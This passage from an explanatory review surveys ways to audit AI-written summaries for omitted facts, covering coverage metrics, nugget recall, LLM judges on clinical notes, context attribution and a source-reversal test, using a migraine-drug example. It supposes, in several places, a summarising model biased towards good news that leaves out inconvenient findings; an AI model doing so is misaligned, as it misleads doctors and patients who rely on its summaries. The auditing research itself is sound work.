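3. It rates how relevant each source fact is to the question, from 1 to 5, and drops those below 3.5.
4. It compares the remaining facts in pairs to see which entail which.
5. Facts that entail each other count as one. A source fact is covered if a fact in the answer entails it, either directly or through a chain of other facts.

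This takes a lot of computation. Comparing nine claims with 20 source facts, and the source facts with each other, would require 740 separate judgments.

In the second method, a model writes questions that the sources and the summary address, then removes duplicates and irrelevant ones. It answers each question from each text separately, discards answers that the text barely supports, and compares the rest. For study 4, one question might be whether the drug affected the number of heart attacks. Both the study and summary B report more heart attacks on the drug than on placebo. Summary A gives no answer, so the finding goes on summary A's list of missing facts.

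The third method uses a single prompt. The model receives the question, the sources and the answer, and lists the facts that the answer covers and those it omits.

One test case asked whether Microsoft Office 2013 works on Windows Server 2022. One Wikipedia passage said it did and another said it didn't, but the answer was simply yes. The single prompt listed one covered fact and two missing ones, for a coverage of one-third. The question method also detected the contrary passage, but it wrongly counted irrelevant information about Windows 11 as missing.

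The entailment method also records which facts contradict each other, although the coverage score ignores this. An auditor could use these records to find some inconvenient facts, such as the passage saying that Office doesn't work, but not all of them. For example, the first migraine trial excluded people with heart disease (I1), which contradicts nothing in summary A but is still a reason to doubt that the drug is safe.

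### Tests on conflicting sources

Dejl and colleagues tested the methods on two datasets in which sources disagree. WikiContradict contains pairs of inconsistent Wikipedia passages, along with AI answers that people have labelled as using both passages, one or neither. ConflictBank contains synthetic texts, some supporting a true statement and others a false one.

Neither dataset includes correct coverage scores, so the researchers checked whether each score was consistent with the labels. In WikiContradict, for example, an answer that used both passages should score 1, an answer that used neither should score 0, and an answer that used one should score in between. The best single-prompt version matched the labels 85% of the time, averaged over the two datasets, and the best question version did so 81% of the time. The entailment method did worse than both with all five models tested.

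This test is lenient because, if an answer uses one of two passages, scores of 0.1 and 0.9 both count as matches. An 85% match rate therefore doesn't mean the method finds 85% of missing facts.

The researchers also checked the lists of facts by hand for 50 WikiContradict examples, without knowing which method had produced each list. They counted an output as fully correct only if it contained no errors at all:

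| Method | Fully correct outputs | Most common problems |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | 48% | Confusing covered and missing facts |
| Questions | 66% | Overlooking relevant facts; listing duplicates |
| Single prompt | 88% | Confusing covered and missing facts; overlooking relevant ones |

The entailment method probably makes more mistakes because it compares short statements without their context. The single prompt lets the model read everything together, which seems to help. However, single-prompt judges have done badly in some other tests.

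The single prompt's results also depended more on the choice of model. Across the five models, the standard deviation of the average match rate was 0.044 for the single prompt and 0.009 for the question method. In some ConflictBank cases, the researchers found that the single prompt failed to match statements in long texts when they had the same meaning but different wording. Answering the same question from each text generally produced consistent answers however the texts were worded. This probably explains some of the difference, but the researchers examined only a small sample from one model.

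An auditor should not compare scores from different methods. When the researchers had AI models answer 500 questions from Reddit using three web pages per question, the most complete model's answers scored 0.71 with the question method and 0.83 with the single prompt, probably because the question method divided the pages into more facts.

### Fixed targets, nuggets and completeness

A simpler measure doesn't require a list of the source facts. It divides the number of supported facts in an answer by a target number, K, and caps the result at 1. With a target of nine, both migraine summaries would score 1, and so would a summary containing nine facts, all favourable. The measure also can't identify which facts are missing. One version sets K to the median number of claims that a group of models makes, so the standard depends on the behaviour of the models being evaluated, as Jafari, Allan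 and Iyyer (2026) point out in *Beyond Precision*.

Nugget recall uses a list of specific facts. A nugget is a short statement that a good answer should contain. Assessors at TREC, the series of search evaluations, have used nuggets since 2003, and Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated the process with a system called AutoNuggetizer:

1. GPT-4o reads the relevant documents and builds a list of up to 30 nuggets, each at most 12 words long.
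2. It labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must include it, or "okay" if it is useful but not essential.
3. The system keeps the 20 most important nuggets.
4. GPT-4o judges whether an answer fully supports, partly supports or doesn't support each one.

The main score is the share of vital nuggets that the answer fully supports. The cap of 20 nuggets would just fit the migraine facts, but it would exclude some facts from a larger set of studies. The 12-word limit per nugget also leaves little room for qualifiers.

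Pradeep and colleagues compared this system with human assessors on 45 sets of answers from the 2024 competition. When people edited the nuggets and checked the answers, their ranking of the competing systems agreed closely with the automatic one (0.89, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). But for rankings of the answers to a single question, agreement averaged only 0.49, rising to 0.66 when the model checked answers against the human-edited nuggets. The fully automatic version is therefore better suited to comparing systems than to auditing a particular summary, and the researchers call it inadequate for diagnosing individual answers.

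People took about an hour per question to edit a list of nuggets and about two and a half hours to write one from scratch.

Scores also depend on who checks the answers. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) covers the 2025 competition, in which assessors checked 20 sets of answers by hand. All 20 scored higher when GPT-4.1 checked them against the same nuggets, and the top set's score rose from 0.39 to 0.48. A year earlier, GPT-4o had been slightly stricter than the assessors.

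The choice of list can affect coverage scores even more. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026*, report results for 25 questions that had both a human-written list and an automatic one. The same model checked the answers against both lists. The median system covered 49% of the vital nuggets on the human list but 16% on the automatic list.

Upadhyay and colleagues also report coverage of subtopics, which is a much weaker test of omission. A subtopic counts as covered if the answer fully supports at least one of its nuggets. If the migraine question had two subtopics, effectiveness and safety, summary A would cover both, because its statement that nobody died would be enough for safety.

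"Completeness" can mean several things. In *FactEHR* (2024), a dataset of medical notes split into facts, a list of facts is complete if it captures everything in the original note. This is a useful check on a reference fact list, but it doesn't measure whether a summary is complete.

*A Multi-Layer Reference-Free Completeness Framework for Retrieval Tuning in ESG KPI Extraction* (Kazemi, Saad and colleagues, 2026) uses "completeness" to mean the share of questions that get a usable answer. The system it describes extracts figures from companies' sustainability reports, and a confident wrong answer can count as complete. Kazemi and colleagues also estimate which figures a report contains by running the system with 16 different search settings. They assume that the report gives a figure if at least half of the settings produce an answer, so they treat a figure that most settings miss as absent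 from the report.

### Who decides what matters

Instead of counting all facts equally, Jafari and colleagues have a language model rate each source fact from 1 to 5 for relevance (how directly it helps to answer the question) and salience (how central it is to the topic). They convert these ratings, r and s, into a weight:

Weight = α × (r − 1)/4 + β × (s − 1)/4

The auditor chooses α and β to set how much each rating counts. Weighted coverage is the total weight of the covered facts divided by the total weight of all facts.

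Suppose a judge gives three of the migraine facts 5 for both ratings and the other 17 facts 2 for both. If α and β are both 1, the three important facts each have a weight of 2 and the others 0.5. The result depends on which three facts the judge chooses:

| Most important facts | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer migraine days in study 1 (F1), no fewer in study 4 (I6), more heart attacks (I7) | 0.41 | 0.62 |
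| Fewer migraine days in study 1 (F1), more patients halving their migraine days (F2), no deaths (F8) | 0.62 | 0.41 |

The first choice makes summary B look better, and the second favours summary A by the same amount. Few doctors would rank F2 above the heart attacks, but a model biased towards good news might, and the weighting can then hide the bias the auditor is trying to measure. An auditor should therefore have someone rate the facts before seeing the summaries, and report the unweighted figures too.

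Some methods judge a fact's importance by whether AI models usually mention it. *MAD-Fact* (2025) has several strong models answer a question, merges their claims into one list, and gives more weight to claims that more models make. This has the same weakness as comparing AI systems' answers to find omissions. Summaries A and B share only favourable facts, so those facts would get the most weight.

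### Learning importance from clinicians

*OmitEHR* learns what belongs in a hospital summary from summaries that clinicians wrote before language models were widely used. Its developers collected notes from 5,000 hospital stays, totalling 2.9 million sentences. GPT-5-mini labelled each sentence by whether the clinician's summary stated it, reflected it indirectly or left it out. They then trained a smaller model to predict which sentences a clinician would include.

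For a new patient, this model ranks every sentence in the notes. A language model then checks whether the AI summary covers the top 100, and the system flags any that are missing.

The smaller model predicted what clinicians had included slightly better than GPT-5-mini did, scoring 0.83 against 0.81, where 0.5 is chance. But these scores measure agreement with labels that GPT-5-mini had produced, and those labels agreed only moderately with clinicians' own judgments.

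A blinded review gives better evidence. Two clinicians examined AI summaries of 25 hospital stays, with the top ten suspected omissions from *OmitEHR* and from a system that used GPT-5-mini to judge importance:

| Confirmed omissions per summary | OmitEHR | GPT-5-mini system |
|---|---|---|
| At least one clinician agreed | 5.64 | 3.32 |
| Both clinicians agreed | 2.84 | 0.68 |

Checking a summary with OmitEHR cost between $0.03 and $0.13, about a sixth as much as having a language model judge every sentence.

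The large difference between the rows shows that clinicians often disagree about what a summary should include. The reviewers also saw an AI-written explanation with each suspected omission, which may have influenced their judgments. The list contained no deliberately unimportant items to test whether the reviewers would reject them.

More importantly, the review covered only omissions that the systems had flagged, so it can't show how many they missed. It wouldn't reveal, for example, any bad news that the systems had learned not to flag because clinicians routinely left it out. An auditor could look for such gaps by having clinicians read a few complete records and list the important facts themselves.

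MED-OMIT, an earlier method described in the OmitEHR paper, weights each missing fact by how much it changes a simulated diagnosis, without relying on past summaries. For the migraine drug, an auditor could similarly weight each missing fact by how much it would change a doctor's willingness to prescribe the drug. This weighting is closer to the idea of inconvenient evidence, but a language model's simulated decision may not match a real doctor's.

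### Other ways the scores can mislead

A longer summary has room for more facts. Zendel and colleagues found that longer answers to the same question tended to have higher coverage, with average correlations between 0.42 and 0.72. Better systems may also write longer answers, so length may not be the whole cause.

Length can make a one-sided summary score higher on coverage than a balanced one. Adding the four favourable facts that summary A lacks would raise its coverage from 0.45 to 0.65, well above summary B's. Summary A would then report every favourable fact but still only one of the eight inconvenient ones.

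*Insider Knowledge* (2026) reports nugget density, the number of covered nuggets per sentence, alongside recall. This discourages padding but doesn't account for the direction of omissions. Readers' preferences don't solve the problem either. In one of Zendel and colleagues' comparisons, assessors preferred the system with lower coverage on 13 of 17 questions.

There is no single correct way to split a text into facts. *Molecular Facts* (2024) cites an experiment in which the average number of claims per biography ranged from 20 to 33, depending on the splitting method. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that the method also affects FActScore, a measure of faithfulness.

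In the migraine example, an auditor could split the rise in blood pressure (I4) into two facts, that it happened and that it affected one patient in ten. Summary A would then cover two of nine inconvenient facts instead of one of eight, raising its score for inconvenient facts from 0.13 to 0.22 without any change to the summary. The auditor should therefore split favourable and inconvenient facts by the same rules, and check whether the coverage gap remains when the facts are split differently.

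Splitting can also lose information. In an example from *FactEHR*'s instructions, the original note records that fluid around a patient's lung had increased since the last scan, but the resulting list includes only the presence of fluid. A summary could leave out the increase and still get full marks.

**Paraphrases.** Summary B says that the difference in headache days "had disappeared by week 24". A checker might not match this to the finding in study 2 that the drug was no better than placebo at that point (I2). It would then wrongly report an omission, and summary B's coverage of inconvenient facts would fall from 0.50 to 0.38. An auditor should read the passages behind any important omission before reporting it.

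Coverage metrics usually expect a summary to include every relevant claim in the source pool, even those from unreliable sources. If the pool contains a web page claiming, without evidence, that a migraine drug causes blindness, a summary that ignores the page would lose marks for the omission. Dejl and colleagues acknowledge this problem and advise using only trustworthy sources. In their ConflictBank test, an answer that gives only the true statement is supposed to score below 1 because it leaves out the false one.

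## Can a model or a human reviewer notice what is missing?

The simplest way to look for omissions is to give a language model or a human expert the sources and the summary and ask whether anything important is missing. Neither is very reliable, but models do better when they first list what the sources contain.

### Finding deleted lines

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested a very basic form of the ability to notice omissions in *AbsenceBench*. They gave 14 language models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked which lines were missing. The documents were poems, number sequences and proposed code changes. A simple program could find every missing line by comparing the two versions.

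The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had an average F1 score of 71 out of 100, and no model scored above 40 on the code. Additions were far easier to find. When the researchers inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of deleting lines, the three models they tested scored about 99 on the poems and at least 86 on the code. The same models scored about 57 points lower on average when looking for deletions. Models also did worse when there were fewer deletions, which is discouraging for an auditor looking for one missing trial result.

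Fu and colleagues suspect that the cause is attention, the mechanism that most language models use to relate parts of a text to each other. For each word, the model looks for relevant words elsewhere by comparing labels called keys. A deleted line, unlike an inserted one, has no keys to find. To test this explanation, the researchers put a "missing line" marker wherever they had deleted something. Average scores rose from 67 to 83 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from 36 to 52 for GPT-4.1-mini and from 40 to 62 for Llama 4 Maverick.

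This result fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because the markers also show the model where to look and how many gaps there are. An auditor couldn't use the markers, because placing them requires already knowing where the gaps are.

All 14 models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. Even a perfect score would not show that a model could audit a summary, because the test involves only exact deletions, with the original alongside, while a summary rewords its sources and has to leave out most of their content.

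### Clinical notes with one planted error

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, August 2026) is closer to a real audit. It tested whether LLM judges could find omissions in notes written by AI scribes, software that listens to a medical consultation and drafts the doctor's note. Fox and colleagues work at Composo, which builds commercial evaluation tools, and one of the methods they recommend is their own design.

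They needed notes from which a particular fact was definitely absent. Notes that clinicians had written for public datasets couldn't serve as the standard, because all 98 that the researchers checked differed materially from their transcripts. They therefore built their own test:

1. A model listed the facts in each transcript without seeing the note, and three further model calls checked the list.
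2. A model corrected the clinician's note against the transcript and the list, to produce a clean note.
3. Models mapped every place where the clean note stated each fact.
4. The researchers deleted a fact, using the map to find its location.
5. Models from two different families checked that the fact was gone, that no other fact had gone with it, and that the note still read naturally.

The first step seems to work well. The model recovered 646 of the 650 facts that human authors had already listed from consultations. Deleting a fact was harder because the same fact can appear more than once in a note, and only 71 of 126 attempts at complete removal passed the final check. Most of the others left a trace of the fact or made the note read unnaturally.

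The finished benchmark has 500 pairs, each with a clean note and a copy containing one planted error. The error is an omission in 298 pairs and an addition or alteration in 202. The main results use 495 of the pairs. All the additions and alterations, and some of the omissions, came from an earlier version of the benchmark that the researchers built differently. Leaving out the older omissions slightly widened the gap between the two kinds of error.

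### What the judges missed

The researchers tested eight judge designs, which covered every combination of three choices:

- The judge checked only whether the transcript supported the note, or also whether anything important was missing.
- It answered yes or no, or gave a score from 0 to 10.
- It answered once, or eight times with the results combined.

Each design's score is how often it rated the flawed note below the clean version, counting ties as half, so 0.5 is chance. The designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 for additions and alterations, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 for omissions.

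In practice, a judge sees one note and has no complete version to compare it with. The design that ranked omissions best flagged 8.3% of notes that had an omission and 6.5% of clean notes, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Two designs flagged more than 40% of notes that had an omission, but they also flagged about 32% of clean ones.

These results come from one family of GPT models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with one of the designs, flagging about 20% of notes with an omission and 2% of clean notes. It was still much better at ranking additions and alterations (0.96) than omissions (0.68). Newer models may narrow the gap, but an auditor should test that before relying on them.

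Changing the instructions didn't help much. Composo's own judge had a prompt saying that omissions are not errors. Deleting that line lowered its ranking score for omissions from 0.52 to 0.51. Telling the judge to report important omissions raised the score to 0.56 and detection from 13% to 26%, but the judge still flagged 12% of clean notes. Asking each of the eight designs eight times instead of once raised their ranking scores by at most 0.05.

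The researchers also used GEPA, a program that repeatedly rewrites a prompt after a model has examined the mistakes in its results. One rewritten prompt improved ranking by 5.2 percentage points on the 20 consultations used to select it, but did 2.3 points worse than the original prompt on 47 new ones. An auditor who tunes a prompt should test it on examples not used for tuning.

All these judges had to answer briefly without reasoning first. Letting a plain judge reason at length raised its ranking score for omissions from 0.57 to 0.67 on a subset of 151 pairs. This helped more than any rewording did, but it also widened the gap between omissions and other errors.

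### Listing the facts before checking them

A judge asked "Is anything missing?" has nothing specific to look for, but can answer "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?" by searching the note. Fox and colleagues tested two methods that turn the general question into specific ones.

The first is a pipeline of separate model calls. One call lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another removes weak or duplicate facts and grades the rest by severity. The model then checks whether the note contains each fact and rechecks any that seem absent. The pipeline flags the note if any critical fact is missing.

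The second method uses a single call. Its prompt, which came from an early GEPA run, tells the model to list the transcript's facts and check each one against the note. At first it worked poorly because the model had no room to carry out these instructions. With room to reason, the model gave most clean notes exactly 10 out of 10, so the researchers could flag any note that scored lower. They ran the method three times and took the majority result.

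They also tried both methods on notes from three commercial scribes. In 87 of these notes, a panel of models had confirmed an omission, and in 174 the panel had confirmed no errors. The table gives the share of notes that each method flagged:

| Method | Planted omission | Clean note | Real note, confirmed omission | Real note, no confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best of the eight designs | 8.3% | 6.5% | 29.9% | 9.8% |
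| Pipeline | 24.6% | 2.7% | 51.7% | 22.4% |
| Single call | 36.9% | 6.2% | 85.1% | 44.2% |

Both methods clearly beat the ordinary judges on the benchmark, but they still missed most of the planted omissions. The single call found more omissions than the pipeline and cost about 5 cents a note, compared with 45 cents. But it returned only a score, while the pipeline identified the missing fact, which an auditor needs to know to decide whether the fact was inconvenient.

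The high false-alarm rates on real notes are partly misleading, because those notes leave out more than the panel confirmed. They still show that a threshold set on artificial examples may not suit real ones. When the researchers reset the threshold so that the single call flagged only scores below 8, the call found 32.2% of the confirmed omissions and flagged 5.2% of the other notes.

Another experiment separated the effect of having a list of facts from the effect of checking each one. A plain judge scored 0.57 on the 151-pair subset, and 0.63 when given the pipeline's list but still asked for one overall score. A simpler version of the pipeline, which gave a separate verdict on each fact in a similar list, scored 0.79. The list therefore accounts for about a third of the improvement, and the separate verdicts seem to account for most of the rest.

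Averaging those verdicts loses much of their benefit. With about 38 facts per note, one omission barely changes the average, which was 0.953 for clean notes and 0.929 for flawed ones. At the same false-alarm rate of 2.1%, a threshold on the average found 7.6% of omissions, while the rule about critical facts found 20.6%. An auditor should therefore keep the list of missing facts as well as the coverage score. For example, dropping the heart attacks (I7) from summary B would lower its coverage only from 0.45 to 0.40.

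This comparison may favour the pipeline, which works much as the researchers did when they built the benchmark. The researchers answer that a cruder method with different prompts, which also listed facts and checked each one, ranked the notes about as well. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best ordinary judge disagreed, without knowing which verdict was which, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten. However, the physician was one of the researchers, and ten notes is a small sample.

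The pipeline's coverage score, however, was worse than all eight ordinary designs at ranking additions and alterations (0.66), because an invented statement doesn't remove anything from the list of facts. An audit that lists facts still needs a separate faithfulness check.

### Facts that survive elsewhere in the note

Neither method could detect when a fact was missing from its main place in the note but restated elsewhere. For example, a note might omit an examination finding from the examination section but mention it in the doctor's overall impression. The benchmark has 57 such pairs in its main set. The pipeline flagged none of them, and the single call flagged four, about the same rate at which it flagged clean notes.

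It is debatable whether these are omissions, since the summary still mentions the information. But Fox and colleagues point out that the mention is almost always under a different heading, so a clinician who checks only the expected section will miss it. They suggest measuring coverage section by section.

In an audit of selective omission, an inconvenient fact counts as reported if it appears anywhere in the summary, so a detector that doesn't flag it is correct about coverage. The problem is how prominently the summary presents the fact, which a coverage check doesn't measure.

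### Agreeing on what is serious

The pipeline's rule depends on someone deciding which facts are critical. When the researchers extended the rule to less serious facts, it found 59% of omissions but flagged 36% of clean notes.

Models don't naturally agree on severity. Two models that graded the same 171 items without written criteria had a kappa of 0.177, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Fox and colleagues then wrote a rubric with three grades:

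- **Critical:** the error would plausibly change the patient's care or create a safety risk.
- **Supporting:** the error weakens the record but probably wouldn't change what happens next.
- **Peripheral:** the error has no plausible clinical consequence.

Kappa rose to 0.662 with the rubric, but the graders also changed. The first two were successive models from one family, while the second two came from different families and graded 683 items. A comparison closer to the original one gave a kappa between 0.50 and 0.56 with the rubric, so the rubric probably helps, but by less than the rise to 0.662 suggests.

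A clinician from outside the research team applied the same rubric to 12 findings from the commercial scribes' notes. Nine grades matched and the other three were one step away. But agreement on a rubric doesn't guarantee good grades on new material. Without seeing the model's grades, the physician on the team graded ten facts that had triggered the pipeline's rule and judged only one critical. After seeing the model's reasoning, the physician accepted six as critical and judged all ten at least clinically relevant.

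An auditor of the migraine summaries could write a similar rubric, but should apply it equally to favourable and inconvenient facts, or the grades could introduce a bias.

### Why one prompt did so well in another study

These results seem to conflict with those of Dejl and colleagues, who used a single prompt to get a model to list covered and missing facts. They checked the lists for 50 examples by hand and found no errors in 88% of them. Three differences could explain the apparent conflict.

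Dejl and colleagues' prompt makes the model list facts, so it is much closer to the two methods that worked for Fox and colleagues than to the judges that failed. Having a model list omissions doesn't seem to be enough on its own. One of Fox and colleagues' judges had a carefully written prompt with eight worked examples and returned a list of critical omissions, but it found only 9.6% of them, with 0.9% false alarms.

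The 50 examples each used a pair of short, contradictory Wikipedia passages. An answer that ignores one passage leaves out a large part of its source material, and the contradiction makes the gap easier to notice. A clinical note in the benchmark lacks one fact out of about 38, and nothing in the transcript contradicts the rest of the note, so the omission is probably harder to notice. Fu and colleagues' finding that fewer deletions are harder to spot supports this, as does the trouble that Dejl and colleagues' prompt had with longer texts.

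The 88% is the share of lists with no errors, not the share of omissions found, and the dataset includes answers that covered both passages. Fox and colleagues instead counted how many of the notes with an omission each method flagged, and reported false alarms separately.

The two studies are therefore mostly compatible, but it is uncertain how well Dejl and colleagues' prompt would work on long sources with only one important fact missing. The nearest test is Fox and colleagues' single call, which missed almost two-thirds of the omissions. Running Dejl and colleagues' prompt on the same public notes would test this more directly. Until someone does that, a single prompt seems reasonable for checking a short answer against a few short passages, but an auditor working with full papers should first list the facts separately.

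### How well people find omissions

Human reviewers also miss a lot, though perhaps not because omissions are especially hard to notice. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some with planted errors. Fox and colleagues report that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the omissions, and about the same share of objective errors. According to PcMED Project's summary of the experiment, *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the physicians missed two-thirds of the erroneous messages on average.

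Other studies that Fox and colleagues collected report higher rates. In one, clinicians who had the source document beside them found about half of the omissions. In another, twelve radiologists found an average of 62% of the words missing from radiology reports, with individual rates from 42% to 92%. Missing words are easier to spot because the remaining sentence may not make sense. Having the sources at hand probably helps reviewers a lot, but the tasks are too different for a fair comparison with the AI methods.

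### When judges and clinicians disagree

A judge can also agree with an expert that an answer is incomplete but give the wrong reason. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with clinicians on two sets of AI answers to medical questions. The models and clinicians had no source document, so they had to decide for themselves what a complete answer needed.

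The judges scored between 0.49 and 0.66 at separating complete answers from incomplete ones, where 0.5 is chance. (This range leaves out one set of results that the researchers excluded as circular.) To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would have had to review at least 90% of all the answers. Adding worked examples made the judges call more answers incomplete, but did not consistently help them tell which answers were incomplete.

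When a judge and a clinician both called an answer incomplete, their reasons fully matched in only 24.6% of cases, partly overlapped in 45.2%, and were entirely different in 30.2%. For an answer about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician's reason was a missing warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen, while the judge's was missing advice on when to stop exercising and on conditions such as pre-eclampsia. GPT-5 Mini classified whether the reasons matched, so these percentages may contain errors.

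One of DeLucia and colleagues' designs checked each answer against a checklist written for that question. It did no better than chance on the set where the model had to write its own checklist. The model based its items on similar questions, whereas Fox and colleagues' pipeline took its facts from the transcript. Listing facts first is therefore not enough, and the list also has to come from the sources.

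Judges may also disagree with each other. In *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs*, Liu, Qiu and colleagues (2025) had three small models classify the treatment advice in medical answers, and their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.118. The study didn't test whether models can find omissions, and larger models may agree more. But the researchers' advice to use several judges and publish their agreement is sensible for omissions too.

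Experts are also an imperfect standard. In another study that Fox and colleagues describe, ten clinicians judged whether an automated reviewer's flags were genuine, and their agreement was 0.24 on a scale where 1 is perfect. An auditor who uses experts to check a judge should therefore have at least two work independently, and compare both their overall verdicts and the specific omissions they name.

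## Can editing the sources reveal what a summary ignored?

Coverage metrics compare texts to judge whether a summary reports a fact. An auditor can also change one fact in a source and see whether anything about the summary changes. Suppose study 4 in the migraine example had found fewer heart attacks on the drug instead of more. Summary B would then be wrong, but summary A would be as accurate as before because it doesn't mention heart attacks.

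An auditor can run this experiment in two ways. One is to keep the existing summary and have a language model calculate how probable its wording is, given the original source and then the edited one. This shows whether the summary's text depends on the fact. The other is to have the audited system write a new summary from the edited source. This is more work, but it can show whether the system would have reported the fact if it had been good news.

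### Scoring a fixed summary

COVERAGE-TRACE, a method developed by Karkehabadi and colleagues, scores a fixed summary. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and gives every possible next token a probability. It can therefore also calculate how probable someone else's text is. For a summary S with T tokens and a source X, the average log-likelihood is:

L(S | X) = (1/T) × Σ log p(token | X, earlier tokens of S)

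The auditor edits the target fact in K different ways, which gives the edited sources X₁ to X_K, and averages the effect:

Dependence = average of [L(S | X) − L(S | Xₖ)] over the K edits

If the summary reports a fact, changing that fact in the source should make the summary less probable, so the summary's dependence on the fact should be high. Low dependence suggests that the summary omitted it.

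Karkehabadi and colleagues tested this on 80 matched pairs of meeting summaries. The summaries in each pair were the same except that one contained a particular fact and the other left it out or made it vague. For example, one summary reported that nearly three quarters of primary schools were doing well, and its partner gave only "a large share". The researchers edited the transcript to change this figure to two thirds, one half and one third.

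The researchers measured success by AUROC, which here is the chance that a randomly chosen summary that omits its fact gets a higher omission score than a randomly chosen one that includes its fact. A perfect method scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. COVERAGE-TRACE scored between 0.764 and 0.825 with four open models. The best method that only compared texts, an entailment model, scored 0.640. Several of the competing methods were simplified versions of published ones, and none used a leading commercial model, so a stronger one might narrow the gap.

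The researchers also checked what the score was responding to:

| Change to the source | AUROC across the four models |
|---|---|
| Several edits to the target fact, averaged | 0.764–0.825 |
| One edit to the target fact | 0.713–0.779 |
| Deleting the target fact | 0.731–0.787 |
| Edits shuffled between examples | 0.533–0.553 |
| Deleting an unrelated passage | 0.493–0.527 |
| One edit to the target fact, adjusted for paraphrase | 0.591–0.624 |

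Shuffled edits and random deletions scored close to chance, so the method responds to the target fact, not just to any change in the source.

The last row shows scores adjusted for wording. The researchers reworded each fact without changing its meaning, measured how much this lowered the summary's likelihood, and subtracted that from the effect of the real edit. This removed most of the method's advantage and left its scores below the entailment model's 0.640. Much of the original signal therefore seems to come from shared wording. A summary that copies "nearly three quarters" becomes less probable when those words leave the source, even if the new words mean the same thing. Some of the drop in scores may be noise, since the paraphrases were generated automatically and four pairs had no usable one. Even so, a low score doesn't prove an omission, because the summary may report the fact in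 its own words.

An automated check also found construction defects in 12 of the 80 test pairs, but excluding those pairs barely changed the results.

The auditor also has to choose in advance which fact to test, so COVERAGE-TRACE can't replace a reference fact list. Testing all 20 migraine facts with three edits each would take 61 likelihood calculations per summary. Many commercial systems don't provide the necessary probabilities. If an open model supplies them instead, the score reflects the open model's probabilities, not how the audited system wrote the summary.

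### Removing sources

Deleting the target fact worked about as well as changing it, which suggests a simpler experiment in which each part of the source material is removed in turn. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) calls the general problem "context attribution". Removal is meant to find the sources that caused the model to write a statement, not just those that support it.

The basic method is leave-one-out. For a response R, the score of source i is:

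Score = log p(R | all sources) − log p(R | all sources except i)

A "source" can be a document, a paragraph or a sentence. If the auditor scores sentences, the sentence about heart attacks in study 4 should score high for summary B and near zero for summary A. A near-zero score for an inconvenient sentence may therefore mean that the summary omitted it.

Leave-one-out needs one model run per source, plus one with everything included, which is expensive for long documents. Researchers have found several ways to reduce the cost:

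- ContextCite removes random sets of sources and fits a simple linear model to the results. In one example, it needed 32 runs for 98 sentences.
- Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, reused earlier calculations, tested paragraphs before sentences and substituted a smaller model for the large one. Together, these shortcuts could make the process more than 300 times faster.
- Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of runs that depends on the accuracy required and not on the length of the prompt. Their guarantee assumes that complicated interactions between parts of the prompt have little effect, and they tested the method only on a small model with about one billion parameters.

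Even exact leave-one-out scores are misleading when sources repeat each other. *Fair Document Valuation in LLM Summaries via Shapley Values* (Ye and Yoganarasimhan, 2025) gives the example of two documents with the same valuable content and a third that adds nothing. Removing either of the first two barely changes the summary, because the other is still there, so all three documents score about zero. But removing both would ruin the summary. The same would happen if study 4 appeared as both a preprint and a journal article.

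Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing credit, deal with this by averaging a document's contribution over all the combinations it could join. With eight documents there are 255 combinations. Ye and Yoganarasimhan had GPT-4o write a summary from each one and rate it four times, which cost about $1.30 per question. They reduce the cost by grouping similar documents and dividing each group's credit equally. *MaxShapley* (2025) uses less than 6% of the tokens of a full calculation, but it does this by scoring how well each source supports each key point instead of testing what happens when a source is removed. For an audit of omission, removing all reports of the same trial together may be enough.

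Removing a source also fails as a test when the model has already learned the source's content in training. Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, compared how four attribution methods ranked the same passages before and after a model was trained on related material. A passage that supports the answer should rank about as high both times. With Llama 3 8B, agreement between the two rankings was only 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. A near-zero attribution score can therefore mean that the summary left out the source's content, that another source repeats it, or that the model could produce it without the source.

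Changing a fact in the sources and rerunning the model gives clearer results than deleting a passage. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a date or other number throughout the retrieved passages and asked the same question again. If the new answer gave the changed value, the model had used the passages, and if it gave the original value, the model had relied on memory. Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could classify came from memory. Leave-one-out distinguished these claims from the others poorly, with an AUROC between 0.541 and 0.667, and ContextCite scored 0.507 on the one model tested. Abbas and colleagues explain that deleting a passage only withdraws support, so the model can get the same value from elsewhere, whereas changing the value makes the answer depend on whether the model uses the passages or its memory.

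### A reversal test

Rerunning the system on edited sources can also test for selective omission directly. The auditor reverses a finding and checks whether the system becomes more likely to report it:

1. Write down the main claim and choose a finding that counts against it.
2. Rewrite the finding so that it supports the claim, keeping its length, position and level of detail. Change every other mention of it in the document to match.
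3. Have the system answer the same question from each version, with all the other sources unchanged.
4. Record whether each summary reports the finding.
5. Repeat this with many different findings.

In study 4, the auditor would change "more heart attacks than on placebo" to "fewer heart attacks than on placebo". A system that treats heart attacks as important should report the finding in both versions. If it reports only the reduction, the direction of the finding probably affected whether it was included, though the auditor should run each version several times because answers vary by chance.

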